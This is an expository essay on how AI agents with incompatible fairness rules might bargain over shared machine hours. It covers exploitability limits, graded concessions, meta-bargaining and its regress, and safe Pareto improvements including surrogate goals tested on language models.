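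In this counterexample, each player follows the rule that favours the other. When each instead follows the rule that favours itself, its payoff is always lower under its partner's rule, so the printed inequality and the corrected one agree. The argument therefore still holds when both agents hold out for more, which is the case that matters most for exploitation.

For the machine hours, the limit is 80 points for A and 48 for B. Suppose A's policy instead settled for 60 hours each whenever B insisted on equal gains. A partner that would have accepted 48 hours under Kalai-Smorodinsky could then get 60 by pretending to believe in equal gains, so A would be exploitable. B would be exploitable too, because a partner that would have accepted 40 hours under equal gains could get 60 by insisting on Kalai-Smorodinsky. If neither agent is exploitable, they use at most 88 of the 120 hours. Stastny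 and colleagues note that the limit applies even if the agents can send each other messages.

An agent counts as exploitable here if any partner could gain by changing its own policy, however small the gain and however rare such partners are. A developer might reasonably prefer an agent that is slightly exploitable and often gets 120 points to one that is never exploitable and often gets nothing. The argument shows that there is a tradeoff, but the best balance depends on which partners the agent will meet.

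Without special care, agents can do much worse than the limit. Stastny and colleagues prove this for repeated games under some further assumptions, such as that the policies are deterministic. For example, suppose A uses 72 hours a day and blocks the machine forever if B ever uses more than 48. B uses 80 hours and blocks the machine forever if A ever uses more than 40. Each policy works perfectly with a partner that follows the same rule, but together they soon leave both agents with nothing permanently. The proof doesn't need the faulty inequality. It relies on the mismatch being wasteful, which means that play must depart from both rules at some point, and each agent then starts to punish. The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training tends to produce them.

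### Conceding only if the other side loses too

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a way to accept unequal terms without rewarding those who demand them. In his example, two agents play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's source code. If both always cooperate they get 12 points each, and if both always defect they get 8 each. One agent offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth, provided the other cooperates in all four. The first agent would then get 14 points and the second 9. The second agent would do better to accept than to get 8, but if it were known to accept such offers, it would never get a better one.

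Now suppose the other side honestly believes that 11 points for you and 13 for it would be fair, while you think 12 each would be. Yudkowsky's rule is to refuse (11, 13) but accept, say, (10, 11). Both sides then get less than the 12 you consider fair, so the other side gains nothing by having a different idea of fairness. It can accept for the same reason, since you get 10 points, less than the 11 it considers fair for you.

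An agent could prepare a series of such concessions, each a little worse for both sides than the last. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the payoffs start at (100, 100) and fall to (98, 99) and then (96, 98). If the terms become too lopsided, the agent should stop conceding, even if the next deal would still be much better for it than no deal. Two agents that do this will usually reach a deal, unless one has a very skewed idea of fairness.

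A and B could leave some machine hours idle so that a concession by one also lowers the other's points. Suppose A considers it fair to get 144 points itself and for B to get 48. For every point A gets below 144, it insists that B get r points below 48. B applies the same rule, but considers 80 points each fair. The table shows the best deal that both will accept.

| Price of a concession, r | Payoffs (A, B) | Hours (A, B) | Idle hours |
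|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80, 48 | 40, 48 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 76.1, 41.2 | 38.1, 41.2 | 40.7 |
| 0.25 | 67.2, 28.8 | 33.6, 28.8 | 57.6 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0 | no deal | 120 |

The first row is the variant that Stuart Armstrong suggested in a comment on the post. Each player names a division it considers fair and gets the share that the other named for it, so neither can affect its own payoff by changing its idea of fairness. Armstrong's outcome is the best that Yudkowsky's approach allows, because neither side will let the other have more than it thinks fair. The argument of Stastny and colleagues implies the same limit.

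The formula makes sense only when both agents overclaim. If A believed in equal gains and B in Kalai-Smorodinsky, each would offer the other more than it asks for, and the shares would add up to 152 hours. Each agent would then find the other's proposal acceptable, and they would only need to choose one of the two.

Another commenter objected that a penalty of zero gives the other side no reason to behave well. Under Armstrong's variant, B gets 48 points whether it insists on equal gains or accepts Kalai-Smorodinsky, but A gets 80 points if B insists and 144 if B accepts. An indifferent B might choose either, and a B with even a slight preference for harming A would insist. A small penalty removes the indifference. If r is 0.1 and B is willing to let A have 80 points, B gets 41.6 points by insisting instead of 48.

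The right penalty also depends on how many agents are pushovers. Yudkowsky imagines a population in which most agents resist unfair terms and a few accept them. Suppose a share f of the agents in A's position give B all 80 hours when it insists, while the rest impose a penalty r. B gains by insisting if its expected hours, 80f + (1 − f)(48 − 64r), exceed 48. With r at 0.1, B gains if more than one agent in six is a pushover, and with r at 0.25, if more than one in three is. With r at 0, a single pushover is enough. A higher penalty protects everyone better but wastes more when two agents disagree honestly, so no single penalty is best in every population.

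At r = 0.1, the waste is considerable, with A getting about 36 points less and B about 23 less than if both had accepted the coin toss between their rules. Some commenters therefore argued that the penalty should approach zero between agents that understand each other's decision procedures and can rely on each other not to give in to blackmail.

The agents also need to know each other's policies or have some way to bind themselves. If they merely name hours at the same time and A expects B to claim 48, A has no reason to claim only 40, because it could claim 72 and still get a deal. Even after agreeing, they will be tempted to share out the idle hours. Armstrong accepted that they could negotiate further, with each side offering to move its idea of fairness towards the middle if the other does too. But if both know they will divide the idle hours later, neither loses anything by insisting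 on its own idea of fairness.

### Refusing at random

Some gains can't be partly wasted. Two firms negotiating over a single contract, for example, may have no equivalent of leaving machine hours idle. In such cases, an agent can accept unfair terms with a probability low enough that the other side doesn't profit on average from proposing them.

In an ultimatum game over $10, a responder who considers $5 fair and is offered $4 would accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if the responder accepts, so it expects slightly less than the $5 it would get from a fair offer. For the same reason, the responder accepts an offer of $1 with a probability just under 5/9. A responder who refused everything below $5 would protect itself just as well but would get nothing from either proposer.

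For the machine hours, B would accept A's demand for 72 hours with a probability just under 80/144, or about 56%. A would expect slightly less than the 80 points that B considers fair for A. B would expect about 27 points, well below the 48 it would get under Armstrong's variant, because a refusal loses the whole gain, while leaving hours idle loses only part of it.

A would likewise accept B's demand for 80 hours with a probability just under 48/80, or 60%. A and B conceded with almost the same probabilities in the random equilibrium of the game without a coin toss, which also left them at the limit for unexploitable agents.

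Randomising works only if B can bind itself to the result and A can't ask again. If the draw comes out as a refusal, B would still rather accept, since 48 points are better than none. If A could repeat its demand once after a refusal, with a fresh draw, B would accept one of the two demands about 80% of the time, and A could expect about 115 points. Yudkowsky warns of a similar loophole in deals that penalise a buyer by selling it less of a good. If the buyer can get the same offer from another seller, it ends up with as much of the good as before, at a lower price.

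The deterrent also depends on seeing clearly what the other side is claiming. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a responder who sees a claim only imperfectly and can accept or contest it. Conflict then happens with some probability even if both sides know each other's preferences perfectly, and it becomes more likely as the responder's view gets noisier. In a repeated game, the responder can deter aggressive claims if the claimant also sees the signal the responder acts on, but deterrence may be impossible if that signal is private. For agents that randomise, this suggests that a partner should be able to check how each refusal came about, for example through a shared random number and a published acceptance probability. Otherwise the partner may be unable to tell honest disagreement from hostility.

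### Fair sets

Scott Garrabrant turned Yudkowsky's idea into a formal procedure, sometimes called nonexploited bargaining, in the series of posts that began with *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017), about agents that can reason about one another's choices. Each player has a fair set, which contains all the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. The set can include outcomes in which the player exploits others. The procedure keeps only the outcomes in every player's fair set and picks one that is Pareto-optimal among them.

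The fair sets might have no outcome in common unless they meet three conditions. First, whatever the other players do, each player must have at least one response that leaves it unexploited. In the machine-hours game, A always has one because it can claim enough hours to block the deal. Second, any mixture of two acceptable responses must also be acceptable. Third, the set of acceptable responses must not change abruptly when the other players' behaviour changes slightly. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one outcome that every player considers fair.

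An example in *Cooperative Oracles* uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, and get 2q − p and 2p − q. If each player objects only when the other gets more, both consider an outcome fair only when p = q. The best such outcome is full cooperation, which gives each player 1 point.

Now suppose each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 points and the other 0.8. For each point a player falls short of 1.1, it requires the other to get 0.1 less than 0.8. In the best outcome in both fair sets, each player cooperates about 77% of the time and gets about 0.77 points. This is the same kind of graded concession as in the machine-hours table, and each player loses a little under a quarter of what full cooperation would have given it.

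The procedure is attractive for separately built agents because, as *Cooperative Oracles* points out, each player can do its part of the work alone, whereas in standard bargaining theory the parties have to find a fair division together. But the procedure doesn't always determine a single outcome. If one player always cooperates and considers any outcome fair in which it cooperates, then every level of cooperation by the other player is Pareto-optimal among the fair outcomes, and the choice between them is arbitrary. The same problem arises when *Cooperative Oracles* later adds a third player who has no actions and whose payoff is the negative of the others' total. Every outcome is then Pareto-optimal, so any outcome with p = q qualifies, including mutual defection.

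The sets also divide outcomes into fair and unfair, with nothing in between. A reader asked about degrees of fairness and was told that the method didn't seem to handle them. Garrabrant stopped the series because a coauthor was turning it into a formal paper, and a reader who later looked for that paper couldn't find it.

### Where the fair point comes from

All these methods assume that each agent already has a fair point. Yudkowsky treats this point as given by "magic", since the agents' utilities have no common unit. Safe Pareto improvements, by contrast, don't require agents to coordinate on what is fair, according to *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026).

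The lack of a common unit affects the choice of the fair point more than the concessions. To concede, A only has to check whether B gets less than it would at A's fair point, and the answer is the same in any units. But A needs to know B's payoffs, including what B could get elsewhere. If B can run its remaining jobs on another machine, a deal that gives it 41 hours may leave it no worse off than one that gives it 48, and B then loses nothing by getting A's concession instead of A's fair point.

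An agent can also choose its fair point as a threat. Under Armstrong's variant, B could announce that A's fair share is only 10 hours, which would cut A's payoff from 80 points to 20 and leave B's at 48. B could then offer to withdraw the announcement if A adopts a fair point that is better for B. Armstrong replied that every system is vulnerable to this, since even when a dictator is picked at random, an agent can threaten to choose a worse outcome for the other if picked. A positive r at least makes the announcement lower B's payoff too, from 41.6 points to 35.6 when r is 0.1. But A would lose 60 points and B only 6, so the threat could still be worth making if B expected A to give in.

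The ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), which dates from 2022, is an attempt to find a fair point that threats influence less. It averages over the orders in which the players could move. In each order, a player gets the amount by which it raises what the players up to that point can secure together, so the last player gets whatever the others couldn't extract. In a bargaining problem, the calculation starts from the best result each side could get without pushing the other below its no-deal payoff. A's best is 240 points, which leaves B with 0, and B's best is 80, which leaves A with 80, so the agents start from (80, 0). They then split the remaining gain equally, counting one of B's points as two of A's because a machine hour gives B one point or A two. The result is (160, 40), with 80 hours for A and 40 for B.

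Suppose B found a way to make A lose 50 points if they failed to agree. The Nash solution would reward B by changing the division from 60 hours each to 47.5 for A and 72.5 for B. The ROSE division would stay the same, because the threat doesn't change either side's best possible result. A button that only destroys the other side's points also leaves the ROSE value unchanged, so nobody has a reason to build one.

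The protection is incomplete because A can still gain from a threat that makes only some of B's responses worse for B, for instance by ruining every choice except the one A wants. A's gain depends on how much the threat benefits A, not on how much harm it would do, so A has less incentive to invent worse threats. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE divisions, and the players may prefer different ones.

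For A and B, the ROSE value is another rule with its own answer. A developer who trusts it can set 80 hours as its agent's fair point, but the agent will then meet partners that consider 72, 60 or 40 hours fair for A. Resistance to threats is a good argument for the rule, but it probably wouldn't persuade a developer whose agent gets 40 hours under ROSE and 80 under equal gains.

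## Bargaining over the rule itself

Agents that can't agree on a fair division might still agree on a way to choose one. A and B could each name a bargaining solution and use a fixed procedure to turn their choices into a division of the machine hours. Economists call this meta-bargaining, and since the 1980s they have studied which solutions self-interested parties would name. Those choices depend on the procedure, so the parties can disagree about the procedure as well.

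### Naming a rule instead of a claim

In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), van Damme has two players each name a rule and claim the payoff it gives them. If the claims are incompatible, the players discard every outcome that gives either of them more than they claimed. They then apply the same two rules to the remaining outcomes, and repeat this as long as the claims are incompatible.

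Suppose A names Kalai-Smorodinsky and B names Nash. The table shows the hours in the first four rounds.

| Round | Most A can get | Most B can get | A claims | B claims | Total claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 80 | 72 | 60 | 132 |
| 2 | 72 | 60 | 65.5 | 60 | 125.5 |
| 3 | 65.5 | 60 | 62.6 | 60 | 122.6 |
| 4 | 62.6 | 60 | 61.3 | 60 | 121.3 |

A's claims fall because the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule depends on the best outcome A could hope for. Discarding the divisions that give A more than 72 hours lowers that best outcome, which lowers A's share. The Nash solution doesn't change when other options are removed, so B claims 60 hours in every round. A's claims approach 60 too, and B gets everything it asked for.

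Van Damme treats naming a rule as a game. If A and B both name Kalai-Smorodinsky, B gets 48 hours but could get 60 by naming Nash, so this isn't an equilibrium. If both name Nash, neither gains by switching. If A names a rule that would give A more than 60 hours, the even split stays available and B keeps claiming 60. If A names a rule that would give A less, A gets less. Van Damme proved that, among the rules he allows, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem.

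The rules he allows must be Pareto-optimal, symmetric and independent of the units of utility. They must also be risk-sensitive, meaning that a player does no worse when the other side becomes more risk-averse. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions meet these conditions, as do many less familiar rules. In any given problem, the payoffs from these rules form a continuous range, so an agent can name another rule that gives it slightly more unless it is already at the top of that range.

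The equal-gains and utilitarian rules are not among them, because their answers change with the units. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the original dispute, in which B believed in equal gains. The agents could still use the procedure, but it would disadvantage A. If A names Kalai-Smorodinsky and B names equal gains, A's claims fall from 72 hours to 56.8, then 49.8, and on towards 40, while B claims 80 every time. If A names Nash instead, A claims 60 hours and B claims 80 in every round, so they never agree. Neither rule's answer changes when options it didn't select are removed.

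This makes the theorem a less independent argument for the Nash solution than it first appears. The procedure works by removing options, and the Nash solution does well because such removals don't affect it, which is the property Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected. Van Damme partly answers this objection by showing that a much weaker axiom, which he calls recursivity, can replace independence of irrelevant alternatives. Someone who rejects Nash's axiom might accept the weaker one. But a developer who thinks B's 80-hour limit should reduce B's share would still see the procedure remove the limit's effect within a few rounds.

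Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, removes the restriction on which bargaining solutions the players can name. His game works for any number of players and again supports the Nash solution.

Van Damme's procedure can also leave hours unused. If A names Nash and B names Kalai-Smorodinsky, A claims 60 hours and B claims 48. Once they rule out any split that gives either agent more than its claim, both rules give A 60 hours and B 48, which leaves 12 hours unused. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) points out that the procedure's outcome isn't always Pareto-optimal and proposes a modified version that leads to the same conclusion about Nash.

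### Procedures that favour other rules

Small changes to the procedure lead to a different solution. According to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* (2003), Chun modified van Damme's procedure so that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is optimal in van Damme's sense. Chun's version isn't always Pareto-optimal either, and the 2003 paper fixes some of its faults while keeping Chun's conclusion. Naeve-Steinweg's *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (1997) modifies Chun's procedure differently, so that only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium in every problem.

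Under a fourth procedure, Naeve-Steinweg shows in *The Averaging Mechanism* (1997), each player does best by naming the rule that gives it as much as possible, whatever the other names. The agents' ideas of fairness therefore don't affect the outcome, which is the discrete Raiffa solution. This solution starts from no deal, moves each side halfway towards the best payoff it could still get, and repeats. For the machine hours, the first step gives A 60 hours and B 40. The second step divides the remaining 20 equally, for totals of 70 and 50.

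The next table shows what A and B would get if both named the rule that each procedure favours.

| Procedure | Rule it favours | Hours (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Chun's modification | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 72, 48 |
| Averaging | discrete Raiffa | 70, 50 |
| Van Damme's original | Nash | 60, 60 |
| Further modification of Chun's | egalitarian | 40, 80 |

A procedure can also start from no deal and raise both agents' payoffs, instead of starting from their claims and reducing them. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, describe the Minimal Agreement Procedure, which improves the disagreement point at every stage until it reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome. One way to improve it is to set each agent's new fallback to the lower of the payoffs the two rules assign it. With Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash, the fallback becomes 60 hours for A and 48 for B. Both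 rules split the remaining 12 hours equally, so A gets 66 and B gets 54. The result is the same whichever agent names which rule.

With Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal gains, the same steps lead to 52.8 hours for A and 67.2 for B. B therefore does much better by naming equal gains than by naming Nash, and in general this version rewards an agent for naming a rule that favours it more. If both agents named rules that gave them as much as possible, the fallback would stop rising at 40 hours for A and none for B. The agents would need to agree on some limit on which rules they may name.

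The pattern also appears in games where the parties don't name rules. *Nash Demand Game and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* studies two versions of the game in which both sides state their demands at once. In one, the equilibrium outcome is the Nash solution. In the other, the range of possible outcomes depends on the probability that the talks break down, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome is the most robust. Each of these results gives the parties a reason to adopt a rule once they have accepted the game, but no reason to choose that game over another.

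### The regress

A would prefer Chun's procedure, which gives A 72 hours, and B would prefer the one that gives B 80. Their claims add up to 152 hours, as they did before the two started to discuss procedures.

Torges argues in general terms that whatever equilibrium, rule or set of starting beliefs the agents pick will favour one of them, so the choice is another bargaining problem. If the agents need a shared standard to solve it, they have to bargain over that standard too, and so on without end. He therefore argues that developers can't simply leave incompatibility for more capable systems to sort out later. Those systems might also have fixed preferences over bargaining solutions by then.

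Bargaining over the procedure instead of the division does not in itself lower the stakes. Someone can design a procedure that leads to almost any division an agent wants. An agent that judges procedures only by their results will rank them exactly as it ranks the divisions they lead to.

The regress would matter less for agents that care about a procedure for its own sake. If A considers averaging a fair way to settle disputes, it might accept an averaged outcome that it would have rejected as an opening offer. People often accept court rulings in this way. But developers would have to build or train that attitude into both agents, and a developer that expects its agent to lose under the procedure has a reason not to do so.

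The argument shows that agreement can't always come from an earlier agreement on how to agree, but it doesn't prove that agreement is impossible. The first shared standard has to come from something else, such as an outside authority, a common habit, a persuasive argument or a situation in which the agents have the same interest.

### Default procedures and higher-order norms

Suppose A and B negotiate on a platform whose operator applies van Damme's procedure unless both agents ask for another one. The agents may name only the rules van Damme allows. If both name Nash, they get 60 hours each. Since this division is Pareto-optimal, no alternative is better for both, so one agent will always refuse to switch, which ends the regress.

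The operator still had to choose the default, and a different choice could have moved the division by as much as 20 hours in B's favour or 12 in A's. If the developers had a say in the choice, they could have the same dispute with the operator that their agents would have had with each other. The operator must also be able to enforce the default, because if B can still block the machine, it can hold out for 80 hours. Without enforcement, a default helps only if each agent expects the other to follow it, which assumes they already agree on which default to use. Even a wasteful default would limit the damage, though. If it left A with 60 hours and B with 48, the agents would be arguing over the last 12 hours instead of all 120.

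Stastny and colleagues also suggest describing the problem in terms of higher-order norms. A policy that complies with a higher-order norm can itself switch between norms. The higher-order norm specifies what an agent should do when its partner follows a different rule, for instance draw a new rule at random after each failed day. In their experiments, every flexible agent used the same switching procedure, so the results show what happens when agents share a higher-order norm but provide little evidence about agents that have different ones.

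Agents can come to agree on a rule even if their higher-order norms differ. Suppose A draws one of its two rules at random after each mismatch, while B always adopts the rule A followed the day before. They agree as soon as A draws the same rule twice in a row, after two mismatched days on average. This is no slower than if both drew at random.

Two agents can end up using different rules even when they have identical norms for switching. If both insist on their own rule for ten days and then adopt the other's, they switch on the same day and are mismatched again. If B insists for twenty days instead, A gives way after ten and B gets its rule. Each developer then has a reason to make its agent wait longer than the other's, so they are again competing over whose rule is used. A higher-order norm ends this regress if the agents' ways of switching happen to be compatible, or if one agent adapts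 to any partner and accepts that some may exploit this.

### Reasoning about axioms

Argument might resolve some disagreements about rules. Torges considers the possibility that advanced systems will look together for the correct axioms, or at least for axioms reasonable enough that both sides can accept the result. Stastny and colleagues propose training agents to deliberate in this way.

A and B would quickly agree on the least controversial axioms, Pareto-optimality and impartiality, but all four rules in the first section's table satisfy both, so this wouldn't help them choose. They might then discuss whether their points have a common unit. If A persuaded B that they don't, B could no longer defend equal gains in points. B could fall back on the Nash solution, which, like equal gains, satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but B's claim would drop from 80 hours to 60. If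 A also persuaded B to replace independence with individual monotonicity, B would move to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and claim 48 hours.

Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, starts from the axioms that the two solutions share. No rule satisfies these shared axioms along with both independence and monotonicity, so agents that find all of them attractive have to give one up.

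The agents could instead weaken an axiom. The same paper studies the requirement that each player get at least the lower of its payoffs under the two rules. In the machine-hours example, A would get at least 60 hours and B at least 48, leaving 12 undecided. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) relaxes the axiom that Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected and obtains a class of rules that includes Nash's as an extreme case. An arbitrator following one of these rules can be thought of as consulting several inequality-averse experts and scoring each outcome by the most favourable of their evaluations. A weaker axiom is easier for both sides to accept, but it allows more rules, and the agents still have to pick one.

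The agents can also work out how many hours they would lose with each concession. B would lose 20 hours by accepting that points can't be compared, so it has a strong reason to find A's argument unconvincing. People's judgments of fairness also tend to follow their interests. In the motorcycle-accident experiment, however, students who first listed the weaknesses of their own case settled more often. Developers could test whether agents also reach agreement more often when they must first argue against their own axiom.

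Deliberation ends the regress only if the agents have similar standards for what counts as a good argument. This also requires agreement one level up, but a less demanding kind, because two agents can share standards of reasoning without having settled anything about machine hours. Agents trained on much the same human writing about fairness may also be more likely to share such standards. But Torges warns that training won't necessarily select for this kind of reasoning. An agent that refuses to be persuaded may earn more than one that follows the argument.

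### When bargainers are unsure of their own principles

So far each agent has been certain of its rule, but people often aren't certain of theirs. They come to a negotiation with several moral frameworks in mind and partly work out which one applies while they bargain. This makes compromise easier to imagine, since a person who is unsure can see the other side's principle as possibly right instead of dismissing it as an excuse.

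Suppose A gives Kalai-Smorodinsky a 60% chance of being the right rule and Nash 40%, while B gives equal gains 60% and Nash 40%. If each claims the average of what its two rules would give it, weighted by those probabilities, A claims 67.2 hours and B claims 72. Their combined claims fall from 152 hours to 139.2, which is still too much. If each instead accepts the division under any rule it considers at least 40% likely to be right, both can accept the Nash division of 60 hours each.

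Uncertainty narrows the gap, but the outcome depends on how each agent acts on it. An agent could average across rules, follow its most likely rule, or accept anything it finds plausible, and two agents might not share the same approach. An uncertain agent is also easier to exploit. If B accepts 60 hours because it is unsure, and A pretends to be certain of Kalai-Smorodinsky, B may be pressured into accepting 48. Agents would need some way to tell whether a partner's confidence is honest or a bargaining tactic.

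### Choosing before anyone knows who gains

The regress depends on each agent knowing which procedure or rule favours it. Suppose two agents have to choose one of the four rules before they learn which of them will have A's payoffs and which will have B's. If each role is equally likely and a point is worth the same to an agent in either role, an agent expects 120 points under the utilitarian rule, 96 under Kalai-Smorodinsky, 90 under Nash and 80 under equal gains. Both agents prefer the utilitarian rule, so they have nothing to bargain over.

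The agents can agree on the utilitarian rule without being completely ignorant of which role they will get. Each only has to think its chance of getting A's role is above one third. An agent that thinks its chance is lower prefers equal gains.

Of these remedies, only this one removes the conflict of interest itself, so the agents don't need to have agreed about fairness beforehand, but they do need a shared way of comparing points between the roles. If both agents scored an hour in A's role at half a point instead of 2, and each had an even chance of either role, they would give B its full 80 hours. If only one of them used that scale, they would disagree again.

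The agreement must also hold once the agents learn their roles. Under the utilitarian rule, whoever gets B's role receives no hours and has no reason to keep the agreement unless something binds it. Deployed agents like A and B already know their payoffs, so it is too late for them to choose this way. Torges argues that developers are still so unsure who would gain from a particular arrangement that the choice looks more like a pure coordination problem, which is a reason for them to act early.

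## Reducing the cost of failure without agreeing on what is fair

A and B could agree only on what happens when their claims are incompatible, without settling what is fair. If a milder outcome replaces the usual failure, and both agents claim what they would have claimed anyway, neither can end up worse off. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how all parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022).

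A safe Pareto improvement changes a game so that every way the original could go has a counterpart that is at least as good for everyone, which means nobody has to predict how the bargaining will go. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives an example of a choice that does require a prediction, in which someone can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give each of them $5. The better option depends on how they would play Chicken, which game theory doesn't settle.

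### A clash that costs 20 points instead of 100

So far, A and B have each received 0 points when their claims clashed. Suppose instead that incompatible claims start a dispute in which each agent loses 100 points and gets no hours. Before bargaining, the agents agree to replace the dispute with a substitute in which each loses only 20 points. These numbers are invented.

| | B claims 48 | B claims 80 |
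|---|---|---|
| **A claims 72** | 144, 48 | −100, −100 becomes −20, −20 |
| **A claims 40** | 80, 48 | 80, 80 |

A still claims 72 hours and B still claims 80. Neither has accepted the other's rule, but each is 80 points better off than it would be after a real dispute. If one of them gives way, the substitute is not used and the payoffs are the same as before.

This works only if the claims stay the same, and a less damaging clash makes insisting more tempting. When the loss from a clash is 100 points, A does better by insisting only if it expects B to concede more than about 74% of the time. When the loss is 20 points, A's threshold falls to 61%, and B's falls from 82% to 68%.

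In the equilibrium where both agents choose at random, they clash in about 4.7% of cases if each agent loses 100 points in a clash, and average 80 points for A and 48 for B. If they kept the same probabilities after agreeing on the substitute, their averages would rise to about 83.7 and 51.7. If they instead bargained harder because they had less to lose, they would clash in about 12.5% of cases, and their averages would fall back to 80 and 48. The agreement therefore has to commit both agents to bargain as if they would still lose 100 points in a clash.

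### Simulated conflict and surrogate goals

In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for further work on these arrangements. The agenda describes two main forms, simulated conflict and surrogate goals.

In simulated conflict, the parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if bargaining fails they accept the result of a simulated fight instead of having a real one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who hold a lottery for a territory instead of going to war over it, with each side's odds equal to its chance of winning the war. Each keeps the same chance of getting the territory and avoids the destruction, but they have to agree on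 the odds, which may be hard if each expects to win.

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a developer gives an agent so that threats fall on something the developer doesn't care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post a year later.

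Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) illustrate surrogate goals with an example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Alice tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has instructed his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can therefore threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns it, she loses the same $100 she would have spent on the advertisements, but Bob loses nothing.

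If both threats work equally well, Alice has no reason to choose the harmless one. To give her a reason, DiGiovanni suggests making the agent as likely to give in to a surrogate threat that is slightly less risky for her as to the real one. Unlike a commitment never to give in, a surrogate goal doesn't hurt Alice. Bob also doesn't have to judge how strong her position is, as he would if he offered her money to leave him alone.

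Surrogate goals could also solve the problem in the machine-hours example. If both agents treat the substitute as a loss of 100 points, they will insist as often as before, but each developer will lose only 20.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can behave this way. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money and a pointless threat, and sampled each model's answer 20 times per threat. Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, as did a procedure with three separate prompts. In that procedure, the model first checks for a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and finally answers the rewritten version from a prompt that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

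The three-prompt procedure also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 points for fine-tuned models.

The experiments used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which could only give in or refuse, and no agent had to decide which threat to make. The results show that a developer can make a model respond to a surrogate threat much as it would to an ordinary one, but Alice would switch to surrogate threats only if she could trust that Bob's agent works this way.

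### Why an agent might decline

All agents gain if they adopt the same safe Pareto improvement, but an agent may still have reasons not to take part. DiGiovanni discusses the danger that the other side will take part and bargain harder because failure has become less harmful. An agent can guard against this by taking part only if the other side's demands are no higher than they would have been without the improvement.

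That condition doesn't help if the other side opts out. B might refuse the substitute and still treat A's willingness to accept it as a sign that A is afraid of a clash. If B then insists more often, A would have been better off not offering. So whether A should take part depends on what it believes about partners who opt out.

The agents may also want different improvements. Suppose each agent would lose 100 points in a dispute. A proposes a substitute in which A loses 10 points and B loses 30, while B proposes one in which A loses 30 and B loses 10. Either substitute is much better for both agents than the dispute, but if neither gives way, the dispute happens. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. It is a milder form of the regress from the previous section, since the two proposals differ by only 20 points for each agent.

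DiGiovanni's agenda discusses another objection, raised by Oesterheld. In the 2022 framework, the parties compare a new set of instructions for their agents with the default of telling them to pursue the parties' true interests. Even if the new instructions are better than the default, a party might prefer some third option, and then it has no reason to agree to them.

### When each side prefers to take part

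DiGiovanni and colleagues study whether self-interested players would take part in reducing the damage when bargaining fails. In their model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code. One kind, which they call a renegotiation program, has a default strategy and works out what would happen if both sides played their defaults. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same better outcome, it plays its part in that outcome. Otherwise it plays its default. The players' beliefs about each other may be wrong, so their defaults can clash.

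They prove that a player always does at least as well in expectation by turning its program into a renegotiation program, under the main assumption that the player is certain nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. This means that a partner that doesn't renegotiate must treat the player's program exactly as it would have treated that program's default strategy. The players also submit their programs at the same time, so neither can raise its claim after seeing that the other is taking part.

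To deal with the selection problem, each program specifies a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single proposal. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The players must use the same rule, but they have no reason to disagree about which one, because each can adjust its own set to get the same result under any such rule.

With this addition, DiGiovanni and colleagues derive a limit on how badly each side can do. Each player has reason to include certain fallback outcomes in its set, and together these guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In their example, two players choose among three meeting times, worth (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1) to them. If both hold out for their favourite slot, they don't meet and get nothing. The lowest efficient payoff is 1 for each player, so they fall back to the third slot,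 which gives each of them as much as giving in completely would have.

Suppose the only efficient divisions of the machine hours are the two that A and B propose. A gets at least 80 points in both and B at least 48, so the fallback is 40 hours for A and 48 for B. The mildest version of graded concession gave the same division. If every division is possible, B's lowest efficient payoff is 0, which it gets when A gets all the hours. The guarantee would then save B from losing 100 points in a dispute, but B could still get no hours.

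Offering this fallback is relatively safe, as with graded concession, because it gives the partner no more than it could have had by conceding. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the limit can't be raised in general, because players in any game of this kind can have beliefs that leave them with no more than the guaranteed payoffs.

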